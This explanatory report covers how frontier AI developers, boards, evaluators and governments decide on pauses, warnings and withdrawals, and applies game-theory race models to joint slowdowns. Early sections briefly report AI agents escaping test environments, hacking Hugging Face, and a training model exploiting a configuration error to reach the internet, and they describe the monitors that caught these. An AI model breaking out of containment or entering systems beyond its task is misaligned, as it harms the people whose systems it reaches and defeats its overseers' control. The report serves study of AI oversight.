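# How AI developers and overseers coordinate in fast, high-stakes decisions

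## Who decides when an AI system may be dangerous, and how fast?

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They train large models on enormous amounts of data, test them and sell access to them. The models increasingly work as agents, which are given a goal and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. An agent that is good at finding security flaws can also break into systems that nobody told it to enter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

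After a discovery like that, people have to decide whether to shut the system down, whom to tell, and whether other companies with similar systems should stop too. Some of these people work for the developer. Others are overseers, meaning anyone who can stop, restrict or review a developer's work, such as a board, a safety committee, a regulator or an outside evaluator. They may have anywhere from an afternoon to months to decide, and the sensible choice for each often depends on what the others will do.

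### The developers and their overseers

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest AI models on public sale. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, and Google's subsidiary Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also compete near the top. All five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists all six among the companies that met government officials on 3 December. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on that list. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run a copy, so a dangerous one would be hard to recall.

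Inside a company, the people who can act fastest rarely have the final say. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a panel of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, that recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. That committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris. Because releases are planned, the power to delay one is much less useful when a system goes wrong during testing in the middle of the night.

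At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the company's safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to build or release next. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' systems pose the danger anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve.

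Outside evaluators see far more than the public does, but the company still decides what to do about their findings. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

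Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In an emergency, time is probably a bigger limit than access, because a four-month assessment can establish whether a developer's monitoring is good but is too slow to help when an alarm goes off.

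Governments have stronger powers but less direct knowledge. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The same department houses the federal testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff now also report informally to a White House office, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the resulting worries about the centre's independence.

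California's process is slower. Under a state law known as SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and state bodies check what they disclose. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The state has also sued OpenAI over the summer's incidents, but a lawsuit cannot stop a training run immediately. The White House accord cannot either. Its signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, and they aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

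### Safety policies and capability thresholds

Developers try to settle part of the question in advance by publishing safety policies, which are rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which one of those rules takes effect. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. It does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind calls its equivalents Critical Capability Levels.

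Developers try to define their danger thresholds concretely. Astra was OpenAI's first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

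Tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, says the company's evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot by themselves establish that it has. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not show otherwise. With Astra, it added monitoring after concluding on 7 August 2026 that the model might be Critical, and announced a firmer finding on 1 September. It acted on a suspicion for more than three weeks, much longer than an emergency would usually allow.

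A safety policy also binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* argues that the policies are good at controlling one organisation's releases but offer little when prevention fails and several organisations must respond together. Mengesha expects that in a crisis the organisations would either be having the critical conversations for the first time or deciding without knowing how the others reason.

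### Four decisions

The quickest decision is to stop one's own system, which a developer can do alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes automatic detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged and have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they should pause the activity. Monitoring of this kind uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

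*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a model stops producing output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a research job. When OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident through its new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test because the engineers already knew what the attack looked like, so a live case in September is better evidence. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

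At that point the responders know that a model has done something it should not have been able to do, but they don't yet know why or whether it will try again. Finding out takes far longer than stopping the model. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A month earlier, while hardening its research systems, it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

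Whoever finds the problem has to warn others, and how quickly they must do so depends on the threat. In the replayed July case, the company would have had a little over a day to alert a possible victim. Other developers with similar models also need the warning, and governments may too. But the finder knows least at the start, when a warning would help most. Under OpenAI's written procedure for external reports, staff first establish the cause and scope, work out whether the law requires a report, and gather the material for the authorities. That is a reasonable way to produce an accurate report within a legal deadline, but it looks slow for warning an outsider that an agent may be about to reach their systems, although the company also considers other outreach. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September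 and began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Channels between countries are even newer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China.

The developer, or a government that can compel it, decides whether to withdraw a released model. By then there is evidence from real use, but there are also customers who rely on the model. If misuse is already under way, the decision must be made within hours or days. OpenAI can take down models that run on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies. *Deployment corrections* (2023) explored contingency plans for cases in which developers' checks before release fall short. Holding a model back before release is easier than withdrawing it later. OpenAI did this with a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed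 more time to meet its safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A joint slowdown requires several rival companies, and perhaps their governments, to act. It can be a pause (a temporary stop) or pacing (slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up). Each company knows its own unreleased systems but can mostly only guess at its rivals'. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately. Company leaders called for pacing in September, but The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* pointed out that competition authorities might not let rivals slow down together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a joint standards body, which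 they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. These efforts take months, and companies might have only days to respond to a shared emergency.

### Why the decisions depend on each other

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, has terms for this. Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, both want to go home at six, but neither wants to leave while the other stays. They are the players, and a payoff is a number for how well an outcome suits a player. Each gets 3 if both leave and 1 if both stay. If only one leaves, that person gets 0 and the one who stays gets 2.

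If Ana expects Ben to leave, leaving gives her 3 and staying gives her 2, so she leaves. If she expects him to stay, leaving gives her 0 and staying gives her 1, so she stays. Ben reasons in the same way. Both leaving is therefore an equilibrium, which means that neither player gains by changing only their own choice. Both staying is also an equilibrium, even though they both like it less. So although both want to go home, each will leave only if they expect the other to leave.

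A company thinking about a pause is in a similar position, though its payoffs may be less favorable than Ana's. If it stops alone, it loses time and perhaps customers, while a rival with a comparable model carries on and the danger remains. Anthropic gives this reason for dropping its promise to meet its strictest standards regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and Anthropic grants that the situation has not yet arisen.

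A single laboratory can pause on its own. OpenAI itself decided to pause in August and September, and it has said that it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic chose to delay the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. Axios's claim that no single laboratory can risk pausing alone is therefore too strong for pauses that last weeks. A pause of many months would be much harder to sustain while rivals kept training.

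Sending a warning hurts the sender and mostly benefits others. A developer that reports an escape invites bad press and lawsuits, and may reveal a weakness before fixing it. If it keeps quiet, another company with the same configuration error stays exposed and has no reason to suspect a problem or expect anyone to pause.

Anthropic's policy makes its commitment to delay depend partly on its competitors. The company promises to delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its decision to delay therefore depends partly on what it believes about rivals' unreleased models,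 which those rivals have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

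## Why might companies that want to slow down keep racing?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, interpret the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. A chief executive risks very little by saying such things, so the remarks are weak evidence of what either company would do. But game theory explains how companies can all prefer a joint pause and still keep going.

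### When pausing is worth the risk

Suppose two companies have similar systems that may be dangerous. Each must choose whether to pause or race (continue at full speed) without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each cell lists the company's own payoff first.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Company races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

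If the company expects its rival to pause, it gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing, so it pauses. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it races. There are therefore two equilibria, as with Ana and Ben: either both companies pause or both race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, meaning that each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will.

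Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing then gives the company 4p on average, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pausing is better only if p is above 2/3. Ana needed only to think it more likely than not that Ben would leave. The company needs more confidence because if the rival races, pausing leaves the company 2 points worse off than racing, but if the rival pauses, racing leaves it only 1 point worse off than pausing.

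A company with no idea what its rival will do might assume the rival is equally likely to pause or race. Pausing then has an average payoff of 2 and racing has 2.5, so the company races. For this reason, game theorists call the outcome in which both race the risk-dominant equilibrium, even though both companies would do better if both paused. With a few hours to decide and no word from the rival, a company may have no better estimate than even odds.

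More rivals make this harder. Suppose a pause works only if three rivals all join, and the company thinks each will do so independently with the same probability. The chance that all three pause must exceed 2/3, which requires a probability of about 0.87 for each rival. Being 80% sure of each one isn't enough, since the chance that all three pause is then only 51%. (Experiments on weakest-link games, where one holdout spoils the result for everyone, study this difficulty directly.)

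This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rivals act independently. If all three would respond to the same alarm in the same way, a 2/3 chance is enough again. A warning that everyone receives, and knows the others have received, can therefore do more than the same facts sent privately to each company.

### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma?

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. A company whose rival pauses now gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If the rival races, the company still gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Reassurance no longer helps, because even a company certain that its rival will pause does better by racing. Someone would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 1 for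 racing alone.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that racing is the better choice for each AI developer whatever the others do, and that coordination is harder than it was for nuclear weapons, partly because compliance is so difficult to verify. His main recent example is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. But the example is weak evidence about AI companies, because two armies already at war have much less to gain from joint restraint than two companies whose products might ruin both of them.

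*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because advocates of racing may overestimate the prize and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. In a forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher calculates how dangerous the technology must be for the race to stop being one. The outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, counts as 0. W is the value of winning the race, D is the size of the loss if the AI destroys everyone, and q is the probability of that loss once someone builds it. A company or country that builds while its rival holds back has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than joint restraint if q is above W/(W + D).

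If doom is as bad as winning is good, q must be above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing to a rival doesn't appear in the formula. Fear of losing is a reason to race only against a rival who is still racing. One reader of the post objected that leaders may value winning more than the post assumes, because a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever.

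All these calculations treat the race as a single choice. If companies can watch each other and respond, even a prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game. Suppose the companies repeatedly play the version in which a lone racer gets 5, with an 80% chance of another round each time, so that they expect to play five rounds in all. A company can follow the rule of pausing until its rival races, then racing in every later round.

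If both companies follow the rule, each expects 4 in each of five rounds, or 20 in total. A company that races from the start against a rule-follower gets 5 in the first round and 2 in each of the other four, or 13, while the rule-follower gets 8. If both race throughout, each gets 10. A company now does better on average by starting with a pause if the chance that its rival follows the same rule is above about 22%.

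Dasdan argues that this kind of cooperation needs patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe, and that AI development fails to meet those conditions. The objection about observation is serious because a rival that takes months to notice another company's actions cannot respond in time. An emergency may also be over before there is a second round.

### The first race model

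Formal work on AI races goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

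A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity towards its rivals, so when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Cutting a little safety raises a team's chance of winning, but it also raises the chance that its win ends in disaster.

A race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a disaster probability of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

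Teams that know nothing each expect to win half the time, and at these settings lowering safety never gains them enough to justify the danger. But a team that knows it is weak will probably lose unless it takes risks. If both teams know everything, the leader can see how close the runner-up is, and it lowers its own safety until the runner-up could catch up only by taking no precautions. For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3.

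The result has exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only its own position. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) likewise finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk. States compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, and harder if they discover they are close.

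A more basic limit of the 2013 model is that its teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond afterwards. They can use information to learn how close the race is, but not to check whether a rival has kept a promise to slow down.

### Choosing a pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two companies that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a pause preserves what it has built but adds nothing.

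Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents how much capability safety research and institutions can handle. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below it. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, never falls as that company moves further above the threshold. If the company pauses above the threshold, its existing system remains hazardous until safety research catches up.

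The companies care only about profit and value early profit more than late profit. Development costs them nothing. Each unit of capability a company gains raises its own profit at a proportional rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

The safe course in this model is pacing, which means advancing at speed g, in step with the threshold. To work out whether companies would pace, Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger to a single number, the effective hazard. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the real hazard, which may rise over time. They then compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

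The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth when both companies race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, the companies gain more from the extra growth than they lose from the danger. Either company can secure that net gain by racing, whatever its rival does, so permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium. Even then, a disaster eventually happens if both companies race forever above the threshold.

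The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the profit growth that a company gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the effective hazard is above this cutoff, a leader gains by returning to the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows down. Permanent racing by both companies is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the first table.

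Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs, so either outcome is possible. This hazard is a rate in the model's own unit of time, not a 90% chance of disaster. If the companies start level at the threshold, both would prefer pacing together, which is worth 0.40 to each for every unit of its current profit, to racing together, which is worth about 0.345.

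Suppose one company is slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.20, which is at the threshold, while its rival has 0.10. If the leader slows down to pacing speed, the racing rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, during which the leader earns about 0.150. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing without its lead, and its total comes to 0.3396. Racing from the start would have given it 0.3448, so a leader that expects its rival to keep racing won't slow down.

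If the rival instead starts pacing once it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370, and slowing down becomes the better choice. The leader would slow down if it thought the chance of this was above about 17%. A failed slowdown leaves the leader only 1.5% worse off here, because its lead was small and it could see immediately that the rival was still racing.

In this model, companies are more likely to pace themselves when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or they are more patient. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can. If safety is already far behind, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and still be exposed to disaster. A slowdown is therefore easier to agree on early, before the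 gap grows large.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Companies have internal AI models that their rivals cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when the company deploys it, so a company that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead before anyone responds. A longer lag allows a larger lead.

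If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the two cutoffs, provided the hazard itself always stays below the upper one, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

With the earlier numbers, and if the hazard is a constant 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40. Racing in secret is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, but up to 0.417 if the rival never notices. The two are equally good if the rival takes about 0.61 units of time to notice, which is a little over half the average time to disaster in a race. If the rival takes longer, a company does better by cheating.

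Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. The evaluators who joined OpenAI under its November agreements might help, but pacing depends on how soon rivals learn that a company has sped up. Deep access does little to help rivals learn this sooner if the findings come out slowly.

Information made the race more dangerous in the 2013 model, but here it makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies can respond to what they learn. A team that learns the race is close may be tempted to cut corners, but breaking a promise is less profitable when the other companies find out quickly. Companies could account for both effects by agreeing to report how fast each is moving without revealing every detail of its capabilities.

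Fudenberg and Koh found a drawback to faster detection in their July model, *Racing to Ruin*. In the model, stopping is permanent and only further development creates danger, so the danger ends once both companies have stopped. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, never stopping is an equilibrium and disaster is certain. But faster news gives each company less to lose by waiting, which tempts it to stop only after confirming that its rival has.

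Companies may also keep racing because they distrust each other. In one version of the July model, each company thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium. When it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. When it is high, two companies that would both respond to incentives are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because waiting becomes so attractive, but still faster detection restores it. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make companies more hesitant to stop.

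### More companies, unknown danger and other motives

Both models have only two companies, while at least five compete near the frontier in the United States alone. Fudenberg and Koh argue that part of their July result extends to any number of companies if all of them immediately see when one stops. Once the danger is high enough, the last company still developing would choose to stop. The second-to-last company knows this, so it can safely stop too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first company to stop. The argument depends heavily on companies seeing every stop immediately, so a single hidden project could invalidate it.

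*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between the automation of coding and the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In the model, each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. It gets the whole benefit of reaching such AI earlier but bears only part of the added danger, since a disaster ruins its rivals too.

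In Gan's baseline, three companies race through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. A rule limiting all three companies would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. But Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the model so that three racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The figures are therefore useful only for comparing one situation with another.

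One company's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If a single company adopts the very low research share that the rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule achieves. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each could gain by speeding up again. Gan adds that the White House accord sets no limit on speed, so it would leave this incentive in place.

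Gan's results differ from the September model's largely because the companies have different options. Gan's companies choose one speed for the whole period, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its acceleration. Real companies can change course, but often do so late and with poor information. The truth probably lies between the two models, and closer to Gan's the longer companies take to find out what their rivals are doing.

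*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the number of companies affects whether they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Above a critical number, each company races even though reaching AGI is worth less than nothing on average. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues trace this to a fixed, industry-wide pool of resources. As more companies share the pool, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety.

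The models also assume that companies know how dangerous the technology is. In reality, companies disagree about the danger, which can prevent coordination even if they can see everything their rivals do. Suppose one company puts the effective hazard in the September example at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.4. The first would pace if it trusted its rival to do the same, but the second thinks racing is better whatever its rival does. Promises to slow down won't change the second company's mind, but evidence about the danger might. The level of danger matters in Gan's calculations too. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if that chance is 75% in a full-speed race, but by 21 points if it is 25%.

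Companies in the September model care only about profit, so a disaster matters to a company only because it ends that company's earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about harm to everyone else. Hostility makes disaster more likely in the 2013 example with two teams that know everything, where halving their enmity lowers the probability from 42% to 23%. A company that thinks a rival's success would itself be a catastrophe may therefore race even when slowing down would be more profitable.

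### An experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. Online volunteers were paired up, and each played a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe opponent, it paid 2.4, compared with 1 for playing Safe. Against an Unsafe opponent, it paid 2, compared with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

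The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups. For example, in a group with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

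Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Their two main preregistered predictions were that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who were generally more willing to take risks would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction, and the 60% and 90% groups barely differed. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which did differ from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

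The positive findings came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they hadn't predicted, and such patterns are more likely to be flukes. The clearest finding was that people followed their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

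The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern was reversed. Theory also doesn't predict that everyone who falls behind will take more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competing states and finds that a state that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it catches up, if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderately hostile.

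The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. Over ten rounds, a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe, and it carried only a 9% chance of a setback even in the 90% group. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk. In most of the theoretical models, a disaster ruins everyone, which gives companies a reason to want a joint pause. The experiment suggests that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but it did not test whether they would stop together to avoid a shared disaster.

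## When is a warning enough for everyone to act together?

Suppose five developers discover in the same week that their models can break out of test environments, and each tells only its own staff. Each may think it is the only one that knows about the danger, so none has a reason to expect the others to pause. Then a government official describes the finding on a call with all five. The companies learn nothing new about their own models, but each now knows that the others know about the danger, and that the others know it does too.

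Before the call, everyone knew about the danger, which made it mutual knowledge. Afterwards it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely. A company in an assurance game needs something close to common knowledge because it will pause only if it expects its rivals to pause, and they will pause only if they expect it to.

An announcement can change what people do even if everyone already knew its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a dinner where two people have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. A lone messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped their own immediately,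 so at the second ring both messy diners realise that they are messy too. Without the announcement, neither could have worked this out, because neither knew whether the other had seen any sauce.

### Messages that may not arrive

Common knowledge is hard to create at a distance. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, describe a version of the classic coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if the enemy is unprepared and both attack at dawn, but a general who attacks alone will lose badly. The first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends a messenger to tell the second, but the messenger may get lost.

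If the message arrives, the second general knows that the enemy is unprepared, but the first doesn't know that the second knows. The second can send back a confirmation, but then he can't tell whether it arrived. The first could confirm the confirmation, and so on, but whoever sent the latest message can't be sure it arrived. If the generals insist on never attacking alone, no number of messages is enough, and they never attack.

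That standard is stricter than most people would want. If messengers get lost only 1% of the time, the generals could agree that the first attacks whenever he sends the message and the second attacks whenever he receives it. When the enemy is unprepared, they would attack together 99% of the time. This works if both generals follow orders. But suppose they had also agreed to send confirmations, and the first general hasn't received one. He may prefer to stay in camp, and the second general may guess that he will.

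In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how far such doubts can spread, using what became known as the electronic mail game. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner together at the restaurant branch where their favourite chef is cooking. There is a 51% chance that he is at branch A and a 49% chance that he is at branch B. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at the right branch and 0 if they meet at the wrong one. If they go to different branches, the one at A gets 0 and the one at B gets −4, because she has to pay for expensive parking.

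Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, her computer emails Joanna. Joanna's computer automatically replies, Lizzi's computer confirms the reply, and the exchange continues until a message gets lost. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

If both know that the chef is at B, going there is worthwhile for either of them only if she thinks the other has more than a 2/3 chance of going too. (This happens to be the same cutoff as in the earlier table for two companies.) The reasoning then goes as follows:

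1. If the chef is at A, Lizzi knows it and goes to A, which is her best choice whatever Joanna does.

2. If Joanna gets no email, either the chef is at A, which had a 51% chance, or he is at B and the email got lost, which had a chance of only 0.49%. She can be about 99% sure that he is at A and that Lizzi has gone there, so she goes to A.

3. If the chef is at B and Lizzi gets no reply, either her email got lost or Joanna's reply did. A lost email is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, because Joanna's computer replies only if the email arrives. If the email got lost, Joanna has gone to A. Lizzi therefore can't be more than 49.7% sure that Joanna will go to B, which is below 2/3, so she goes to A.

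4. If Joanna gets the email but no confirmation of her reply, the odds are the same. Her reply probably got lost, in which case Lizzi has gone to A, so Joanna goes there too.

The same reasoning applies to every longer exchange, so after 17 messages both still go to A, as if nobody had sent anything. A more reliable connection doesn't help, because whoever is waiting for the next message always thinks her own last message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply to it.

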